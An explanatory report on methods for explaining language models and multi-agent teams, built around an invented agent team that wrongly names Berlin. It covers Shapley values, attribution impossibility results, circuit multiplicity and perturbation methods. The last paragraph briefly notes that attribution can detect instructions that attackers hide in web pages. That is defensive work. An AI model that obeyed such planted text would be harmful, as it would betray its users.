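# Explaining large language models and the multi-agent systems built on them

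## What is to be explained, and what an investigator can see

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Explanation methods are techniques for finding out why a model produced a particular text or took a particular action. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary program code. Many models now also work as agents that search the web, run programs and write messages to one another, so one model's mistake can appear in another's answer. An explanation then has to cover where the mistake started as well as why it happened.

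### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, so that "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "loan". A feed-forward step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the list that is already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses, in slightly different notation, as

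$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the layer adds.

These intermediate lists are the model's activations, and they depend on the text the model is processing. The model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network, stay the same from one text to the next once training has set them.

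After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-word prompt that "Berlin" should complete. A good model assigns "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

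An answer of two hundred tokens is the result of two hundred such choices, but most current methods for tracing a model's internal computation explain one specific token at a time, according to Barez and colleagues. If the software draws tokens at random, the same question can get different answers, so part of the explanation for a single answer may be chance.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models to produce these intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because longer reasoning lets the models solve harder problems. The model generates a chain of thought token by token, like any other output, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, but it is not a direct record of the model's activations.

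### From a model to a team of agents

On its own, a language model keeps no memory between uses and cannot act on anything outside the text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers add to turn it into an agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons, plans and selects an action. A tool such as a search engine carries out the action, and the result goes into memory for the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an agent more simply as a model that uses tools in a loop and responds to their results.

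The code around the model matters as much as the loop. *SIA* (2026) uses "scaffold" for all the fixed code and text in an agent: the standing instructions at the start of every prompt, the program that sends the model's requests to the right tool, and the program that extracts the final answer. Two agents running on the same model can behave differently because their scaffolds differ.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share tools to do a task. Anthropic describes two common arrangements. In one, a central model splits up a task and hands the parts to others. In the other, one model produces a draft and another reviews it. For example, an invented team with a planner, a researcher and a checker uses both. A user asks the team where West Germany's parliament sat in 1980. The correct answer is Bonn.

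1. The planner receives the question and makes a plan.
2. The planner asks the researcher to find the city.
3. The researcher runs a web search, which returns one page on the German parliament today and one on its history.
4. The researcher reports to the planner that the parliament sat in Berlin, which is false.
5. The planner drafts an answer from this report and sends it to the checker.
6. The checker approves the draft.
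7. The planner tells the user that the answer is Berlin.

A trace is the ordered record of such a run, with the inputs, outputs and tool results of every step. Without it, the user sees only the planner's last sentence, and the planner only repeated what it had received. Qi and colleagues describe this as a general problem of closely linked agents, in which an invented fact or a misdirected message passes through many rounds until the original cause is hard to find.

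### Five ways to ask why the answer was wrong

"Why was the answer wrong?" sounds like a single question, but people who ask it can want quite different things.

Some people want to know which words in the input mattered. When the researcher wrote its report at step 4, its input contained the planner's request and both search results. The page on the present-day parliament may have pushed the output towards "Berlin" while "1980" had almost no effect. An attribution is a score for how much each part contributed to an outcome. Scores for single words can miss the effect of words in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and the match between the two supports the verdict. Similarly, "1980" can help the researcher only in combination with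 the dates on the history page.

An engineer might instead ask about the internal state that produced "Berlin". The activations at step 4 may have carried the information that the answer was Bonn, even though the model gave "Berlin" a higher probability, or they may have lacked that information. The text at step 4 would be the same in both cases, but the repair would differ. Better search results would help a model that lacked the fact but might do little for one that already had it.

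In step 4 the researcher wrote "Berlin" instead of "Bonn", and in step 6 the checker accepted it. If either had avoided its mistake, the user would probably have received the right answer. Investigators of failed runs often look for a decisive step, roughly the earliest one after which the run could no longer succeed. Whether that is step 4 or step 6 depends on how likely the checker was to catch the error, which an investigator can't determine by reading the trace.

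Which agent was at fault depends partly on what each agent was supposed to do. The researcher made the false statement, but the checker's only job was to catch false statements. The planner could have asked for a source and did not. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that explaining a team's behaviour means tracing both which agent did what and how their collaboration produced the result, and that methods built for a single model do not directly address this.

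An error can also come from the system's design. If the scaffold sends the checker only the draft, without search results or a search tool, the checker can rely only on its training, and replacing it with a somewhat better model may change little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, warns that components that are safe in isolation can still make an unsafe system when combined. An investigation that stops at the agent that made the mistake would miss this kind of cause, even though it is often the easiest to fix.

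All five answers can be true of the same run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses notation to distinguish explaining a single output from explaining a run. A single prediction is $y = f(x)$, and an explanation relates the output $y$ to the input $x$. At each step $t$ of a run, the agent is in an internal state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets back an observation $o_t$. The run $\tau$ is the ordered list of all of these up to the final state. Success or failure is a property of the whole run, so the questions become why the agent chose this tool, why it dropped a strategy, or why it failed to recover after an error.

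### What counts as an explanation

In this report, an explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or behaviour. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, define interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision and explainability as the techniques that make this possible, but they note that many writers use the two words interchangeably. Barez and colleagues define interpretability as trying to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. In their view, observing outputs is not enough, because two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them differently, and one may be using a shortcut that will fail on new cases.

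Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out. Sun calls explanations simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of what happens inside a model, and judges them on three qualities. A faithful explanation reflects what drove the output. A plausible one makes sense to a reader. A useful one helps the reader do something, such as decide whether to rely on the output.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the planner asks the researcher why it wrote "Berlin", and the researcher replies that several historical sources confirm it. That reply sounds convincing, but it is unfaithful if the output came from the page on the present-day parliament. A reply that the city came from that page, with no regard to the year, would be a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) separates these two cases and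 treats the convincing reply as the greater concern, since there is evidence that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong. A persuasive explanation can make an error harder to spot than no explanation would.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test that goes beyond asking readers for their impression of an explanation. It checks whether a person who has read the explanation can predict what the model will do. If the researcher's stated reason is that it relies on historical sources, a reader would expect it to answer "Bonn" whether or not the page on the present-day parliament is there. But it answers "Bonn" only when the page is gone.

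Explanations also differ in how much they try to cover. Some explain one output, such as the "Berlin" at step 4, while others explain general behaviour, such as the checker's tendency to approve claims without a source. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that summaries across many runs show what tends to accompany failure but miss where a specific run went wrong. Conversely, even with a complete account of the Berlin error, the team's owner would not know how often to expect another one.

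### Levels of access

How well an investigator can answer any of these questions depends on what they can inspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate this with a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, prompts and tool calls, but cannot look inside the model. The company that made the model can check whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator investigating the same incident sees only the harmful outputs, and has to report its conclusions with less confidence.

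The table sets out six kinds of access and what each would add in the Berlin case.

| Access to | What the investigator has | In the Berlin case |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | What went into the system and what came out | The user's question and the answer "Berlin" |
| Written reasoning | The chain of thought before an answer or action | Any reasoning the researcher wrote before its report, or the checker before its approval |
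| Token probabilities | The probability of each candidate for the next token | How close "Bonn" came to "Berlin" at step 4 |
| Full traces | The inputs, outputs and tool results of every step | All seven steps, including both search results |
| Weights | The model's own numbers, and with them the means to compute, read and change its activations | The computation inside the researcher's model |
| Training data | The texts and feedback that shaped the model | Passages that link the German parliament to Berlin or to Bonn |

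Black-box access means seeing only what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box access means being able to read and change its weights and activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, so anyone can have white-box access to such a model, though its training data may still be secret.

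Writers use the label "grey-box" for different kinds of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies it to the chain of thought, token probabilities and some activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts token probabilities as grey-box, but sometimes includes the chain of thought in black-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the label for the access a company has when it runs someone else's model, which covers logs, prompts and tool-call records but not the weights. Two investigators who both report grey-box access may therefore have quite different evidence, so it is safer to name the evidence itself.

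An investigator can have one kind of access listed in the table and lack another. Someone with the weights of the researcher's model but no trace could study the model for months and still not be able to reconstruct step 4, because the activations at that step depended on the exact text the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe access as fragmented in practice: someone has the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the standing instructions. Some evidence also disappears quickly. Systems rarely save activations or the full text assembled for the model at each step, and a provider can update a model without notice, after which the same input may no longer give the same output.

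Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the deploying company's position, with access to traces but not weights, the most common in practice. Outside evaluators usually have less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading companies' models had the same public access as ordinary users. It adds that the few pilots that revealed a chain of thought tended to be short and limited, with some providing only a set of static examples.

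## What theory says about dividing credit and combining explanations

An investigator with the full trace and every model's weights would still have to decide how to divide the blame for the Berlin answer between the researcher, which made the error, and the checker, which let it through. Cooperative game theory, which studies how people who work together might share what they earn, has had a standard method for such problems since the early 1950s. Newer results show limits on what the scores from explanation methods can reveal. All these results apply to language models and teams of agents only if those systems meet the theorems' assumptions.

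### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's method, now known as the Shapley value, starts from a function $v$ that gives a number to every coalition, meaning every possible group of team members. The number is what that group achieves. When a member joins a coalition, the change in $v$ is the member's marginal contribution. The Shapley value of member $i$ is a weighted average of these contributions:

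$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the team of $n$ members, and $S$ runs over the coalitions that do not contain $i$. The formula gives the average amount $i$ adds when the members join one at a time in random order. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

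In their lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain why some averaging is necessary. In their example, the full team earns 1 and any smaller group earns nothing. Each member's contribution to the full team is therefore 1, but the team has only 1 to divide. Shapley's formula gives each of the $n$ members $1/n$, because only the last member to join adds anything and each member is last in $1/n$ of the possible joining orders.

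Shapley chose the formula for its properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to what the team achieves, and a member who never makes a difference gets nothing. Symmetry means that the shares do not depend on how the members are labelled, so interchangeable members get equal shares. Linearity means that if two games are added, each member's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms.

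To apply it to the team from the Berlin run, let $v$ be the team's accuracy over many questions when error-free substitutes replace a given set of agents. The invented figures below show the accuracy for each set and how much each further replacement would add.

| Agents already replaced | Accuracy | Planner adds | Researcher adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
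| Planner | 0.45 | – | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Researcher | 0.70 | 0.05 | – | 0.10 |
| Checker | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – |
| Planner and researcher | 0.75 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Planner and checker | 0.70 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Researcher and checker | 0.80 | 0.05 | – | – |
| All three | 0.85 | – | – | – |

With three agents, the weights are 1/3 when nobody else has joined, 1/6 for each case with one other agent, and 1/3 when both others have joined. For the researcher this gives

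$$\phi_{\text{researcher}}=\tfrac13(0.30)+\tfrac16(0.30)+\tfrac16(0.15)+\tfrac13(0.15)=0.225$$

The same calculation gives 0.175 for the checker and 0.05 for the planner. The shares add up to 0.45, the rise in accuracy from 0.40 to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 is the error rate when perfect substitutes replace all three agents, so those errors must come from something else, such as the search tool or the scaffold.

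The number of runs needed to compute exact shares grows quickly with the number of agents. A fourth agent would double the table from 8 rows to 16, since every existing set could occur with or without it. Ten agents form 1,024 sets and twenty form more than a million, and measuring the accuracy of each set takes many runs. A prompt of 200 words has about $10^{60}$ subsets, so anyone who scores its words this way has to estimate their shares from a small sample of subsets.

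### Why an average share does not identify who failed

Replacing the researcher alone adds 0.30 and replacing the checker alone adds 0.25, but replacing both adds only 0.40, which is 0.15 less than the sum. The gains overlap because some questions need only one of the two replacements. For example, an error-free researcher would not have written "Berlin", and an error-free checker would have rejected it. The Shapley value splits the 0.15 equally, so it subtracts 0.075 from each agent's solo gain.

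One possible set of 100 questions behind the table looks like this:

- The original team answers 40 correctly.
- Replacing the researcher is the only single repair that works for 15.
- Replacing the checker is the only one that works for 10.
- Replacing either the researcher or the checker works for 15.
- Replacing the planner is the only one that works for 5.
- Nothing works for the last 15.

If either repair would fix the Berlin question, the researcher and the checker each get 1/2 for that run and the planner gets 0. On a question that only a better researcher would fix, the researcher gets 1. By linearity, the researcher's average share over all 100 questions is (15 + 7.5)/100 = 0.225, which is not its share in any single run.

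The accuracies in the table also don't determine how each run failed. Suppose instead that 10 questions need a better researcher, 5 need a better checker, 20 need either one, and 5 need both. If the planner's 5 stay the same, all eight accuracies are unchanged. Finding out which kind of failure the Berlin run was requires replaying it with one agent replaced. Even then, an equal split would not settle which agent failed at its assigned job.

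### What attribution scores cannot predict

SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies Shapley's idea to a single model. The members are now features, parts of the input such as the income on a loan application. People often read the scores as predictions, taking a positive score for income to mean that more income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this reading can be no better than guessing.

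Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, which is a reference set of inputs:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the baseline. A linear method scores each feature on its own whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

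Now suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near $x$, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that one is true, both for the least favourable model. If the user sees only the scores, then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

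A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for each.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness requires the score to equal the output at $x$ minus the baseline average. If two models give the same output at $x$, but one is rising there and the other falling, we can make their baseline averages equal by changing the models only far from $x$. Both then have the same score, although someone who wants a higher output should increase the feature slightly in one model and decrease it slightly in the other.

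The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around $x$ and that the baseline reaches beyond the range the user is asking about. They add that the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The result has exceptions. Most attribution methods give the right answer for a linear model, and the gradient, the model's rate of change at $x$, is reliable for very small changes.

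A worst-case theorem does not establish whether trained models are easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether scores could show which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The networks were small, so the experiments do not measure how often the problem occurs in language models.

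Whether the theorem applies to text depends on the question. Swapping one word for another allows thousands of possible values, which seems to meet the condition on discrete features. A word that can only be kept or deleted has just two values, as does an agent that can only be kept or replaced. The theorem as stated does not cover those cases, but the worked example has a similar problem. The researcher's share is 0.225, but the owner would gain 0.30 by replacing it before the checker is replaced and 0.15 by replacing it after.

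*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions. Scores for individual features can fail with just one group of correlated features, so the paper proposes scoring the group as a whole. In the team, that would mean treating the researcher and checker as one unit. The unit adds 0.40 whether or not the planner has been replaced, so its score does predict the effect of replacing both agents in it. The score doesn't help an owner who can afford to replace only one of them.

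The way out that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to define the question precisely and then query the model many times. To find out whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ ever changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, they try $n$ random changes. If the output can never change faster than $L$ per unit, this test raises no false alarms and has

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

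With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of about 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten features require an estimated 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of just over 90 per cent.

### One behaviour, many valid mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network runs and where. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces a behaviour by itself. If two different circuits reproduce the same behaviour, it may not have a single mechanism.

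Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly, and an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network's activations matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even after interventions on those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

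Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

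This counterexample, found by enumeration, refutes the idea that the field's standard criteria guarantee a unique explanation. It depends on those criteria and on building explanations from logic gates, and it doesn't establish how many explanations a large language model has. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They point out that uniqueness may not be necessary if an investigator only wants to predict or control the model.

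Researchers have since looked for the same thing in language models in several experiments. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but seemed to do the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction under the same conditions also gave different circuits.

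*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite on the last point. It varies seven choices that an analyst has to make and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. If circuits are interchangeable, it hardly matters which one an investigator reports; otherwise, two careful investigators could make different predictions about the same model. The two works could both be right, because they vary different things.

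*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a test much like the table of agents. It used riddles that take an intermediate step. In one about *The Lion King*, the model has to think of Simba to reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was Simba, which often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In some of the riddles where overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could also change it alone, so there was more than one sufficient repair, as with the researcher and the checker. This happened in 3 of 10 such riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

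The result can also depend on what "removing" a part means. In a separate test on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent. Replacing their values with those from other questions barely changed that preference. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, with no sign that it was about the city in question. Removing an agent involves the same choice, since replacing it with an error-free substitute, a weaker model or an empty message would give different values of $v$.

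### Whether explanations of the parts combine

The simplest proposal for a team of agents is to keep using single-model methods. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* suggests applying SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs around one input) and treating another agent's message as one more feature. This is sound for one agent at one step, because the planner's model receives the researcher's report as text and Shapley's axioms hold whatever the source of the text. The limits on attribution also apply. At step 5, the scores would probably point to the word "Berlin" in the report, but they could not explain why the researcher wrote it. The review cautions that single-model methods miss how agents collaborate and acknowledges that scores from agents with different contexts are hard to combine. It is a conceptual survey and doesn't test the proposal.

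Zhu and colleagues argue that the approach breaks down for whole systems, partly because SHAP needs a meaningful result for all $2^n$ coalitions, while most coalitions of an agent's components are either undefined or certain to fail. They are right about undefined coalitions, though substitutes can often fill the gap, as in the table. But Shapley values exist even when coalitions are certain to fail, as with the team in the lecture slides, which fails if any member is missing. The formula also doesn't require contributions to be additive, as the overlap between the researcher and the checker shows. The stronger objection is that three irreplaceable agents on a team always get one third each, which is of little use for finding a fault.

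They argue more broadly that explanations of different components have no common unit, since one might score pixels and another list tool calls, and that errors spread over time. In their example, a mistake at one step constrains the reasoning two steps later and causes a visible failure only after seven. They add that outputs become later inputs. They conclude that system failures cannot be reduced to the sum of component explanations, but offer no theorem or experiment to support this.

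Feedback by itself does not make a system impossible to analyse in parts. Let $s_t$ contain everything the acting agent has available at step $t$, and let the scaffold determine the next state from what has happened so far. The probability of a whole run is then

$$P(\tau)=\prod_t p(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_t$ is what comes back. A complete account of how every agent and tool responds, together with the scaffold, therefore determines how the system behaves. A loop only makes the product longer.

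Nobody has a complete account of this kind for a language model, and the available summaries can leave out details that matter. If another team's researcher is wrong on 30 of 100 questions and its checker misses half the false claims in a standard test, the team might let through 15 errors. But it might let through all 30 if both agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes, or none if the checker happens to be reliable on those topics. The two error rates are the same in each case, so they aren't enough to predict how many errors the team will let through.

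Correct explanations of separate steps can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose the page on today's parliament made the researcher write "Berlin", and the researcher's report made the planner repeat it. Both explanations can be true even if removing the page from the researcher's input would not change the final answer. Without the page, the draft would say "Bonn", but a checker that has the same page and corrects drafts itself might change it to "Berlin".

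This example proves only that explanations of single steps need not combine. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, argue more broadly that explanations should cover the whole system, including which tools it used and how the results causally affected its behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that teams of agents may have properties that studying individual agents does not explain well, and compares such teams to flocks of birds and markets. The comparison makes the idea plausible but does not show how often teams have such properties.

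Sometimes the explanations do combine. If the checker in the Berlin run received only the draft, the page could affect the answer only through the researcher's report. If the checker would also have approved "Bonn", the page explains both the researcher's answer and the team's. The trace records what the checker received, but testing whether it would have approved "Bonn" requires a replay.

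## Experiments that change the input

The simplest kind of replay is to run one model again with part of its input changed. If the researcher's model stops writing "Berlin" when the page on the present-day parliament is removed, its answer depended on that page. Many explanation methods repeat this test with different parts removed and turn the results into attribution scores. Others use the model's weights to estimate these scores without removing anything.

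### Leaving out one part at a time

Leave-one-out removes each word, sentence or passage in turn and records how much the output changes. A change can be too small to alter the answer, so investigators usually measure probabilities. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used questions with two possible answers and computed the log-odds $\ell$, which compare the two. The score of part $i$ is the difference that removing it makes:

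$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x),\qquad \Delta\ell_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without }i)$$

A positive score means that the part pushed the model towards "true".

This requires token probabilities but no access to the weights. Chlenski and colleagues tested eleven models, including closed ones such as GPT-4.1, but had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families because users cannot see their token probabilities. Studying those models would require sampling many answers and counting them. In the main experiment, Chlenski and colleagues removed 27,516 segments, one at a time, from 3,270 prompts. Including the unaltered prompts, that comes to about 340,000 runs across the eleven models, though each run only has to produce a one-word answer.

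Leave-one-out fails when two parts of the input supply the same information. Suppose two sentences in the search results each place the parliament in Berlin, and the probability of "Berlin" is 0.90 with both sentences, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither. Each sentence gets a score of only 0.02, although together they raise the probability by 0.70.

### Removing several parts at once

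LIME, a method from 2016, avoids this problem by removing parts in random combinations:

1. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the original output.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the parts present, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) writes the formula as

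$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted number $\phi_i$ is the part's score.

SHAP (2017) uses the same formula but aims for Shapley values. Its KernelSHAP version does this by changing the weights in step 3. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP concentrates on very small and very large sets of parts, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see. Fitting every possible set would give the exact Shapley values, but for a long text KernelSHAP has to use a sample. The invented case has only four sets, and each Berlin sentence gets 0.35.

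Neither LIME nor SHAP needs the model's weights. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output and that a missing word can still get a score. SHAP fixes both problems, but the investigator still has to decide what to put in place of a removed word. TransSHAP adapts SHAP to explain text classifiers, and TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for language models by random sampling. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by computing exact values for a simpler model that looks up similar passages. These values explain the language model only as far as the two models behave alike.

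A score of 0.35 each also doesn't show that either sentence would have been enough. Showing this requires a score for the pair, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), one general framework for such scores cannot handle more than about 20 parts. *SPEX* (2025) reaches about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for similar accuracy.

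### Using the weights instead

An investigator who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a token change slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. But if the Berlin sentences have already pushed the output close to its maximum, a slight change to either will make almost no difference, so both may get scores near zero.

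Integrated gradients, from 2017, deals with this by starting from a baseline $x_0$, such as an input of zeros, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input $x$:

$$A_i=(x_i-x_{0,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores from integrated gradients should add up to the change in output, $f(x)-f(x_0)$. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found that they often do not in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can jump along the path, and the gradient does not capture the jumps. Over 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 56 per cent of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the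 gap at 200 steps to 17 per cent. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only methods whose scores add up, so it does not strictly apply to integrated gradients on such a model.

Relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. At each layer it divides the score among the numbers that fed into that layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the extra rules that language models needed for the multiplications inside attention and for the steps that rescale activations. The whole calculation can run as one backward pass with modified gradients, according to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026). Keeping the total constant does not guarantee that a token's score matches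 the effect of removing it.

| Method | Needs the weights? | Computing cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | One run per part, plus the original |
| LIME | No | One run per random copy |
| SHAP | No | One run per sampled set of parts |
| Gradient | Yes | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | One forward and one backward pass |

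Newer methods combine the two approaches. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) masks the tokens of interest, measures how far the probability of the response changes, and uses a backward pass to divide the change among the tokens. Each token's score shows whether it supported or opposed the response. When the task was to find a relevant passage in a long irrelevant text, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant material than FlashTrace, an earlier method.

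For all of these methods, the investigator must decide which tokens can receive a score. When a model has already written "The parliament sat in", those words help predict "Berlin" and will receive part of the total score. On 120 short questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total and the question only 25 per cent. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen allowed only the prompt to receive scores, almost half of the prompt's five top-ranked tokens changed.

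### Why attention weights are weak evidence

With the weights, an investigator can also read off how strongly the model attended to each word, without extra computation. But an attention weight only measures how much one position drew on another. The information it drew may have been unimportant, or later layers may not have used it. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns can give the same prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises other researchers' reply that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

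Chlenski and colleagues compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each segment of text. One model's attention explained a median of 90 per cent of the variation in another's, and one model's leave-one-out scores explained a median of 45 per cent of the variation in another's. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in another's leave-one-out scores. Because attention was so similar across models, a model's own attention would probably not predict its leave-one-out scores much better.

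### Scoring retrieved passages

Scoring every word takes a lot of computation when a prompt contains several web pages, and the result is hard to read. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, scored whole sentences instead. Their method removes random sets of sentences, computes the probability that the model would still write the original answer, and fits a linear formula much like LIME's. The fit favours formulas in which most sentences score zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few of them. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method needs the probability of a fixed answer but not the model's weights.

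Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish a source that supports a statement from one that caused the model to make it. The page on today's parliament does not support the claim that West Germany's parliament sat in Berlin in 1980, so a search for supporting evidence might miss it. ContextCite would give it a high score if removing it made "Berlin" less likely. Scoring sources by their effect also helps to find hidden instructions that attackers plant in web pages. In tests on two kinds of attack, the planted text was the highest-scoring source more than 95 per cent of the time.

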